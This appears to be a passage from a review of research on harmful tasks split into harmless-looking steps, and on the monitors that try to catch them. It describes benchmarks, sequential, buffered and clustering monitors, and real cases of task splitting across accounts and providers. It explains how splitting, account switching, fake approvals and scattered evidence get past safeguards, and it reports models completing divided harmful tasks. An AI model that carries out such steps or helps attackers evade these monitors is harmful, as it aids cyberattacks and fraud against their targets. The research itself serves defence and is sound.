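A similar test by Pramod and colleagues suggests that both descriptions can be right. They inserted harmless requests into 582 harmful conversations, which raised the average length from 30 messages to 42, and set each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. Recall fell by one to five percentage points, depending on the monitor. For a sequential monitor based on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the published figures imply a fall from 97.5% to about 94%. A defender could fairly call that monitor robust because it still catches most attacks,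 but the share it misses more than doubled, from 2.5% to about 6%.

The drop in the original test may have been larger, since Chen and colleagues describe the amount of unrelated material as massive. "Recognition" may also refer partly to the agents, which must detect the harmful goal themselves when no monitor is present. Pramod and colleagues lengthened only the harmful conversations, so their test doesn't show whether harmless conversations that switch between subjects cause more false alarms.

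### Agents that see one step at a time

DecomposedHarm's agent tasks started as ordinary harmful tasks that researchers then divided. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that such tasks may not divide cleanly, so some steps still reveal the goal. They built their benchmark, DecompBench, from tasks that consisted of interdependent steps from the start. They generated 253 tasks from 101 handwritten templates, which cover eight kinds of harm such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks are set in a simulated company with working databases, file storage and chat. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine steps, six on average.

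To check whether the steps look harmless alone, Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 of them to three moderation models, without the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% harmless, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. One person checked a sample of 150 steps and agreed with each model on at least 94% of them. Qwen3Guard, the strictest of the three, flagged about 53 steps, so at least 200 of the 253 tasks would get past it even under a rule that stops a task when any step is flagged.

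The team then gave seven models each task twice, once whole and once in steps. They counted a divided task as refused if the model declined any of its steps, and counted any task as completed only if the result passed every check.

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
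| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the other models did, partly because they refused more often. Refusals account for about a quarter of Opus 5's failures on these tasks and a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the remaining cases the models tried and made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A later model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore complete more of the harmful tasks even if it refuses just as many. The tasks do require a capable model, since a small version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed completed none of the undivided tasks even though it never refused.

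Kothamasu and colleagues tested no monitor and left defences to later work, so the only defence in these results is each model's own willingness to refuse. They also cleared the conversation after every step, to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. The model could therefore connect the steps only through the files and records that earlier steps had changed. The refusal rates measure what a safeguard can do when it sees each step alone, and they may underestimate how often the same models would refuse within one continuous conversation.

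### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Pramod and colleagues make the comparison that DecompBench leaves out. For the 582 harmful and 583 harmless divided tasks for agents in DecomposedHarm, they had Gemma 4 write the agent's side of each conversation, including invented results for its actions. Monitors then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 as it unfolded. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, including those for conversations with unrelated requests mixed in. For each column, the researchers chose the best threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless conversations.

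| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in that message | 78% | 33% |
| The conversation so far | The goal of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model picks out | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 93% | 50% |
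| Requests and results so far, with a prompt by Chen and colleagues | The probability of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to about 4%. The gain varied by monitor. On the conversations without unrelated requests, recall rose from 90% to 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 35% to 95% for Mistral Small 3.2.

A monitor that reads single messages caught 78% of tasks whose steps are supposed to look harmless, partly because it rates what the agent does rather than what the user asks. In 312 of 512 conversations, the agent had already committed itself to something harmful before the step that completed the goal. Many of these tasks therefore become recognizably harmful sooner than those in DecompBench seem to, and context would probably give a larger advantage on tasks whose individual steps looked more harmless. The researchers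 also showed Gemma 4 the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which might have left clues in them. However, when they regenerated 50 conversations without showing it the goal, the sequential monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before.

A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for blocking users automatically. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with 96% recall would raise about 1,050 alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. The one-message monitor would raise about 1,280, so at this setting the extra context catches more attacks, but an alarm is only slightly more likely to be correct. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

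Raising the threshold can't always meet a lower limit on false alarms. If a monitor gives its top score to 5% of harmless conversations, any threshold that flags anything flags at least that 5%. Pramod and colleagues tested the first three monitors in the table on two kinds of attack, and at a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. Some of the prompts by Chen and colleagues had no usable threshold even at 10%. With Gemma 4, the four versions that include worked examples gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. With another monitor model, Qwen3.6, two of the four had a usable threshold. The worked examples that had helped small models catch attacks could thus also make them flag more harmless conversations.

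The results support the claim that a sequential monitor can be small, since one with two billion parameters separated harmful from harmless divided tasks with an AUC of 0.94. Step-by-step reasoning was harder to justify. With Gemma 4, the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as much text when it reasoned this way, and its AUC rose by at most 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it wrote 38 to 113 times as much text and its AUC fell slightly.

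The other kind of attack in the benchmark is prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. On these attacks, the monitor that rates the overall goal of the tasks was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. The instruction is in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys it, so harmless and harmful conversations look equally bad. Rating the agent's current action instead raised the AUC to 0.985, and lowered the AUC on divided tasks by less than 0.01.

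### Flags that come early, and flags on refusals

The last column of the table counts a flag only if it comes after the agent first commits to a harmful action and no later than the action that achieves the goal. Almost all the other flags came too early. The table also uses the thresholds that make the monitors look best. When the researchers set the threshold in advance using separate harmless conversations, the monitor that rates the overall goal raised its first flag in the right period in only 4% of the harmful conversations, and the one that rates the current action did so in 21%.

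These low figures partly reflect the definition. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation for the harmful action, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two concerned actions that were already harmful, and one had no basis. An early flag still prevents the harm, and it doesn't raise the false-positive rate, which counts only flags on harmless conversations. But a reviewer who sees only the preparation may struggle to decide whether to stop the user.

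The researchers also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. The monitor that rates the overall goal flagged 82% to 99% of these copies with nine of the ten models tested. It often flagged the refusal itself, since declining to help with fraud seems to confirm that the conversation is about fraud. Monitors that rate the agent's action mostly flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. These flags are false alarms that waste reviewers' time if the monitor's job is to interrupt agents, because the agent was about to stop anyway. But they are useful evidence if its job is to find users who keep attempting harmful tasks.

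The benchmark provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. In a small trial, a language model reworded the agent's messages to get past the monitors but could not change the agent's actions. With up to five attempts per conversation, it succeeded on no more than two of 40 divided tasks in any setting. An attacker who can also choose different actions has more ways to evade the monitors.

### Measuring what the answers reveal together

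A sequential monitor judges what a user seems to want. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the user has learned. Most safety tests check whether each answer is permissible, but a set of permissible answers can settle a question that the model would refuse to answer directly. If p₀ is a person's confidence in the forbidden answer before the conversation and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

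p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ makes the second rise count 100 times as much (1.98 against 0.02, with natural logarithms). This reflects the danger better, because a person with a confidence of 0.009 still doesn't know the answer. In tests on 744 questions that content filters would block if asked directly, small models got more information from a larger model by asking related harmless questions than by using a standard jailbreak method, and they triggered the larger model's filters less often.

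Glukhov and colleagues then define what a safeguard would have to guarantee. It meets a limit ε for k questions if the expected leakage, averaged over the answers it might give, is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every starting belief in an assumed range. Now suppose the safeguard guarantees this only for single answers and keeps no record of earlier ones. The leakage from k answers is then at most

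kε + Σ (j from 2 to k) I(j),

where I(j) measures how strongly the jth exchange depends on the earlier ones, given what the person believed at the start. If there is no such dependence, the sum is zero and the limit grows in proportion to the number of answers.

Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, so that a guess has a confidence of 0.25, and each response may leak at most ε = 0.02. One response that reaches this limit raises the confidence to about 0.27. Fifty independent responses have a combined limit of 1.0, which would allow the confidence to rise to 0.8, a leakage of 0.93. To keep the total leakage at 0.02, the safeguard would have to limit each response to 0.0004.

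Such a strict limit also affects honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the information an honest user gains from an answer is at most

ε + min(U + B).

Here U is the uncertainty left about the honest user's question given an adversary's beliefs about a harmful one. B is the information that the answer gives the adversary in favour of permitted conclusions. The minimum runs over all harmful questions and all the assumed beliefs, so the harmful question closest to the honest one usually sets the limit. A question about pruning roses has little to do with any weapon, so U is large and the limit hardly matters. But if the same facts answer both a toxicologist's question and a poisoner's, U is close to zero. The toxicologist can then learn little more than ε, unless the answer also gives the poisoner information in favour of a permitted conclusion.

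Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, until researchers showed that combining data sets could identify people anyway. The response was differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much each release can reveal about any one person. A safeguard for language models could likewise randomise its answers, though this would make them somewhat less useful for every user.

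The measure would be hard to apply to real conversations because an operator would need to list the forbidden answers and estimate what each user already knows. Multiple-choice questions make both possible in an experiment. The measure also covers only knowledge, whereas an agent can delete records or send money without telling the user anything new. Finally, the bound for k answers assumes a safeguard without memory. A monitor that kept a running estimate of the leakage could allow more in the first answer and become stricter as the total rose, as long as it received all the questions.

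### Long conversations and ordinary work

The main objection to judging everything together is that a few important steps may get lost in a long conversation. In principle, extra text can't lower Xu's bound, but monitors can fall well short of it. Xu tested nine language models on transcripts in which an assistant might have given one customer's data to another. The models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy on the version where a 20-line program could identify every leak. In a related comparison, telling the models what to check raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of the shortfall came from not knowing what to look for.

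Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that current frontier models miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts, which can exceed 500,000 tokens. Reminding the monitor to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtler ones. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the text that Gemma 4 generated averages only about 1,400 tokens per conversation, or 1,800 with unrelated requests mixed in. A recall of 96% at that length is weak evidence of how well a detector would monitor an agent that works for days.

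Long transcripts can also make harmless work look suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that standard monitors gave harmless runs of a simulated banking task higher suspicion scores than malicious runs beyond 30,000 tokens. Repeated checking also accumulates false flags over a long conversation, as in GAVEL's whole-conversation window. A threshold chosen on short conversations is therefore unlikely to suit long ones.

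These results suggest that the problem is more with rereading an ever-longer transcript than with combining evidence. A monitor can instead keep a short record of the relevant evidence and judge that. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that scored only extracted passages kept a recall of 93% and had the best timing. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a two-stage method in which the monitor keeps a ledger. In contexts of more than 50,000 tokens, this method raised the average difference in score between malicious and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

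The record has to preserve the connections between steps, or the monitor will again evaluate each step separately. Xu cites a test by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a coding agent spread an attack over several proposed changes to a program. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were only given more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

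## Harmful tasks divided between accounts and models

A sequential monitor can connect requests only within one conversation. If someone sends each step of a harmful task from a different account, or sends some of the steps to another company's model, each conversation is short and looks ordinary, and rereading it gives the monitor no more evidence.

### Two documented cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The software also tracked progress and combined results from many sessions, so the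 agents worked without the wider context. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Dividing the work concealed its purpose but not its volume. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several every second, and Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts there were or how the group divided the work between them. A slower operation would presumably have attracted less attention, but the group would have lost much of the speed it gained from using AI.

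*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat-intelligence group, uses evidence from the attackers' side. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save logs of a user's prompts on the user's computer, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed such logs online. Some of the hackers had spread risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of one toolkit, Hephaestus, used more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Cisco Talos found a series of successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had objected. It attributes this to guardrails evaluating each request on its own.

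Most of the hackers didn't need to divide their tasks, because the models usually complied once a user claimed to have permission. The logs come only from people who carelessly exposed them, and may not show whether a provider later banned the account. The logs show that some attackers divide tasks, but not how often they do so or how often providers catch them.

### A record for each user

A provider could keep a record of each user's requests across conversations and judge them together. Testing this defense requires questions that weak models can't answer and stronger models refuse. Weak models can already answer most of the questions in safety tests, so dividing those tasks to get help from a stronger model gains nothing. Models rarely refuse the questions in harder tests, so there is no reason to divide them.

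In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a collection of difficult questions that models refuse to answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing biology test to make them more harmful, then filtered the results.

| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Three capable models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
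| Safety-trained Claude models refuse the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

An appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, not 4,800, but at most about 1% survived by either count. Agreement between models replaces expert review, so some of the answers treated as correct may be wrong.

In the main test, a weak model without safeguards turned each harmful question into several independent queries to a stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

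| Stronger model | Asked directly | Through independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 82% |

The gain over direct questions exaggerates what an attacker would learn. If each multiple-choice question has four options, like those in the original biology test, guessing alone gives 25%, and GPT-5 added about 26 percentage points over guessing, compared with about 50 over direct questions. The gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from better reasoning, because dividing questions that a model was willing to answer made its answers worse. The gains were smaller on a set of cybersecurity questions, which the models refused less often.

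Brown and colleagues then tested how well detectors could recognise the individual queries. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on these queries, little better than chance, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of exactly these attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89 respectively.

The simplest record is a rolling window of the user's latest requests, fewer than 100 in this test. It worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful but failed when most were harmless, because the revealing requests dropped out of the window before enough of them accumulated.

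The researchers' alternative was a buffer that holds the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history. A language model reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses that user's later requests.

| Model that judges | AUC, single requests | AUC, users with a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

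The larger model was worse at judging single requests but gained far more from the buffer, probably because it was better at working out what the requests had in common, which a model must do for a record of weak evidence to help.

Mixing in harmless requests still caused many more false positives with every classifier the team tried. One reason is that harmless requests take up places in the buffer, which holds a user's 30 most suspicious requests. Suppose 5% of a user's harmless requests look more suspicious than the steps of a divided task. With 400 harmless requests in the history, about 20 rank above the steps, which leaves ten places for the steps. With 4,000, about 200 rank above them, so the buffer contains none of the steps. The buffer also makes busy harmless users look more suspicious than new ones, because the top 30 of 4,000 requests will look worse than the top 30 of 40, even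 if both users use the model in the same way.

The test also differed from a real service in that its harmless users asked about the same kinds of biology as the harmful ones, whereas most real users never mention the subject. This made the two groups harder to separate than they would usually be, so the AUCs don't give a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

All of this assumes that the provider can link a user's requests through a stable account. Brown and colleagues point out that opening many accounts takes effort and that switching between them may itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks, like those banks use, but didn't test whether these would keep attackers to one account.

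### Grouping requests by content

A provider can avoid relying on accounts by grouping requests according to what they are about. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this. Like the site-wide count of failed logins at the Berkeley laboratory, it pools evidence whatever its source, but it pools only evidence on similar subjects. It handles each new request in six steps:

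1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. The text joins the closest cluster if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
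4. **Sum.** Each cluster stores its suspicious texts in order of score, without exact duplicates. The monitor adds up the k highest scores.
5. **Count.** The monitor checks whether at least k of the stored texts exceed a minimum score.
6. **Review.** If the sum and the count are both high enough, a language model reads the strongest evidence from the cluster together with the new request, then allows or refuses the request. It gives more weight to related evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

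A request that looks very suspicious by itself also goes to review, whatever the rest of its cluster contains.

Steps 4 and 5 form a threshold rule. If s₁ is the highest score in the cluster, s₂ the next highest and so on, the cluster goes to review when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > H and sₖ > m,

where H is the limit for the sum and m is the minimum score. The sum allows several moderate signals to add up to an alarm. The minimum prevents one or two high scores from doing so without support. The unit of observation is the cluster, which can include conversations from any number of accounts.

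Suppose k is 4, H is 2.4 and m is 0.5.

| Highest scores | Sum | Scores above 0.5 | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 | 2.50 | 2 | No |
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 2.25 | 4 | No |
| 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 2.50 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.70, 0.60 in one cluster and 0.65, 0.55 in another | 1.30 and 1.20 | 2 and 2 | No |

The last two rows contain the same four scores. When the scores are split between two clusters, neither cluster reaches the limit, so the monitor has the same weakness as any other threshold rule. However, an attacker who can choose which account sends a request has less control over which cluster it joins.

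Clustering also makes the monitor fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 earlier texts were grouped into 2,000 clusters, the monitor would compare a new request with the 2,000 cluster centres instead of every text. The review is the slow part, but few requests need it. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of a standard monitor, which scores each conversation on its own.

### Results in simulated traffic

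Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on divided versions of 50 cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model coordinated each attack, and GPT-5.2 agents carried out the parts without being told the goal. A standard monitor caught nearly all of the exercises, at a modest false-positive rate, when the parts were in one conversation, but only about 20% when they were in separate conversations, as if from different accounts.

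For the main test, the researchers scattered the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, mostly records of AI agents writing code or using websites. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard monitor that also used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
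| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Recall here is the share of whole attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a refusal. The monitor therefore has several chances to catch each attack. Even one that refused 2.72% of all conversations at random would catch about 13% of attacks made up of five conversations. Counting whole attacks may also explain why the standard monitor does much better here than the earlier 20%.

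The stateful monitor was better at every setting in the table, but with only 50 exercises, the difference between 65.8% and 55% is about five attacks. The gain is clearer in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations to reach 85% recall.

The stateful monitor also led to refusals sooner. On a measure of the slowest detections, an attacker completed about 25 harmful turns before the first refusal, compared with 37 under the standard monitor. Missed attacks count at their full length in this measure, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them.

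More harmless traffic weakens the stateful monitor. With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, it reached 87.2% recall at a false-positive rate of about 3%. With 100, its false-positive rate was 4.3% at 85% recall. A standard monitor doesn't have this problem because other people's conversations don't affect its scores.

Clusters also collect harmless texts that look suspicious. Suppose 1% of the harmless texts on some subject score above 0.5, and four such scores are enough for a review. A cluster of 100 harmless texts has about a 2% chance of containing four or more, but the chance rises to 99% in a cluster of 1,000. A provider with millions of users would have to raise the thresholds, make the clusters narrower or remove old evidence sooner, and each of these changes would make some divided attacks harder to catch.

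Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47%, is high for a system that refuses requests automatically. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, about 400 would have a wrong refusal. The rate would probably be higher among security professionals, because many of them train with exercises in exploiting software. The test's policy prohibited all such exercises, and most of the harmless conversations were about ordinary programming and web tasks.

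### Two months of red-teaming

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments for every request, which a real attacker couldn't, and they could erase the monitor's memory and start again.

They found that related evidence sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, as in the bottom row of the four-score example. Ambiguous texts also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms.

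To fix the first weakness, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to match each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the closest one. In the example, a request related to both clusters would bring all four scores together, and their sum of 2.50 would trigger a review. This again enlarges the unit of observation, so it can also bring in more harmless evidence. To limit false alarms, the monitor removes duplicates, ranks the remaining texts by suspicion and shows the reviewing model only the highest-ranked ones.

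In some attacks, the red-teamers tried to deceive the reviewing model, for example with fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which they divided a task within one conversation. Since the red-teamers attacked several versions of the monitor, these figures may not apply to the final one.

The monitor unexpectedly also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often from new accounts, and the variants resemble each other enough to fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged both jailbreaks and divided tasks more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

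Brown and colleagues expect that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts can still hide evidence and complete some of a task. The monitor depends on the parts sharing something the embedding can represent, and the red-teaming showed that they don't always do so.

### Tasks divided between providers

Attackers can also use more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can combine models to do harm even when each model is safe by itself. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, found that a weak model without safeguards can consult a strong, well-aligned model to complete some harmful tasks it cannot complete alone. They argue that defences must track where queries come from and what the answers make possible when combined.

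Dividing a harmful task between models matters most when the models with safeguards are much more capable than those without. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, one coordinating model solved none of ten hard exercises alone but between 37% and 40% with help from GPT-5.2. A stronger coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and between 90% and 100% with help. Attackers will have less need to send anything to a provider that might be monitoring them as improvements are made to models that anyone can run privately.

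Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real operation that used several providers. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the service as fully human, but most of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another provider's model suggested replies for the human staff, and a third model produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

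No provider could have pieced together the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the operation and shared details with the other AI companies, Apple and Google. Companies share such details after an investigation has found something, so the sharing can't help a threshold rule trigger that investigation. If the rule requires four suspicious texts and an operation leaves two with each of three providers, no provider starts an investigation. Pooling the texts automatically would solve this, but competing companies would have to exchange their customers' conversations before anyone had established wrongdoing.

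Attackers can also change providers when a model refuses. One hacker studied by Cisco Talos spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. The first provider's records would end after a series of refusals.

### Innocent users and private conversations

Keeping a record for each account relies on each account belonging to one person, which often isn't the case. Anthropic found an account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that combined those messages could find a harmful pattern that no single customer was responsible for. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity would have appeared under the account of the company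 that owned the key, so banning that account would have punished one of the victims.

Clusters can also wrongly connect people, because they group texts by subject. Suppose 30 students on a computer security course ask for help with the same exercise. Their requests are similar, come from different accounts and look moderately suspicious, so the cluster could easily go to review. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help if each student words the question differently. The reviewing model must then distinguish a class from a coordinated attack using only short extracts from the conversations. Under its instructions in the study, it should not refuse a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security exercises, but the instructions also include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

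The consequences of a mistake depend on what the system does next. The cluster monitor refuses one request, and the student can ask again or look elsewhere. The buffer in the 2025 benchmark blocks all of a user's later requests, so it would need stronger evidence or a way for users to appeal.

Both systems also have to store conversations. The cluster monitor keeps extracts from the most suspicious ones and shows them to a language model when someone else sends a related request. One person's words can therefore affect how the system treats another user long after the conversation ended. Deleting the extracts sooner would protect privacy and reduce false alarms from old evidence, but the monitor could miss a slow attack whose early steps had been deleted. The provider could delete the extracts and keep only the scores and embeddings for longer, but the reviewing model would then have no text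 to read.

Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways researchers linked to states of concern evade its controls. It argues that providing advanced biology help safely will require keeping some data and knowing who users are and which institutions they work for. That would make misuse easier to trace, but legitimate researchers would have to share more information to get help.

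### What providers disclose

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigators, and summarised each account's activity. Such summaries let investigators judge an account's behaviour as a whole, but they don't necessarily connect the account to others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called *safety context*, which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI evaluated it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals harmful intent. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems flag as potentially high risk. This resembles the safety margin on Anthropic's newer models, but applies only to flagged users. A wrongly flagged user loses some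 help but can keep using the model. OpenAI also monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, but to catch misbehaviour by the model, not the user.

Google reports that a group with suspected links to China used Gemini at several stages of one intrusion campaign, from researching its targets to removing data. Google says that intelligence about known groups and their campaigns drives its approach to detection. Such intelligence can connect dissimilar activities, which clustering by subject can't do, but it works best against groups that investigators have already identified.

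These publications mostly describe what the companies caught. A count of banned accounts can rise because misuse has increased or because detection has improved, and readers can't tell from it how many attacks went unnoticed.

### Too few reliable labels

Providers may not know their own recall either, because calculating it requires a list of the harmful cases, including those nobody noticed. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, knows of no public data set of language-model use labelled for misuse, and says providers are unlikely to release one because it would reveal how much misuse they had missed, expose them to legal claims and show attackers which behaviour the detectors look for.

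Lee therefore simulated the users of an imaginary AI company, including groups of accounts acting together. The simulation records which sessions were really malicious and the incomplete, delayed and partly wrong labels a safety team would have. Lee trained a detector on this data and measured the area under its precision-recall curve. This score summarises the share of a detector's alarms that are real at each level of recall, and its maximum is 1. The same detector scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against the safety team's labels.

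Missing labels alone can cause a gap of this size. Suppose 1,000 sessions are malicious and the safety team has identified 300 of them. A perfect detector flags all 1,000, but only 30% of its alarms match the team's labels. The team might then reject the detector, or raise its threshold until it flags few cases the team didn't already know about.

The score of 0.993 is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real traffic, because the same simulation produced its training and test data, and real attackers won't follow the simulation's rules. The gap between the scores is more useful because it shows how much incomplete labels can distort a detector's measured performance, though the size of the gap in practice depends on how many cases a provider's team misses.

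Labelled examples are also hard to collect when misuse is rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a provider has to examine ten million requests to find 1,000 examples. Divided tasks are even harder to label, because a reviewer who looks at one part has no reason to call it malicious until someone discovers the whole operation. Lee left out operations that combine several kinds of abuse, because recognising them requires evidence from many accounts and Lee's detector judges one session at a time.

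The cluster monitor also needs labels. Brown and colleagues set its limits using separate data, where they knew which conversations belonged to an attack because they had created the attacks. A provider would have to set them from operations it had already uncovered, such as the one Anthropic noticed in 2025 because of its volume. Those limits may be wrong for lower-volume operations.
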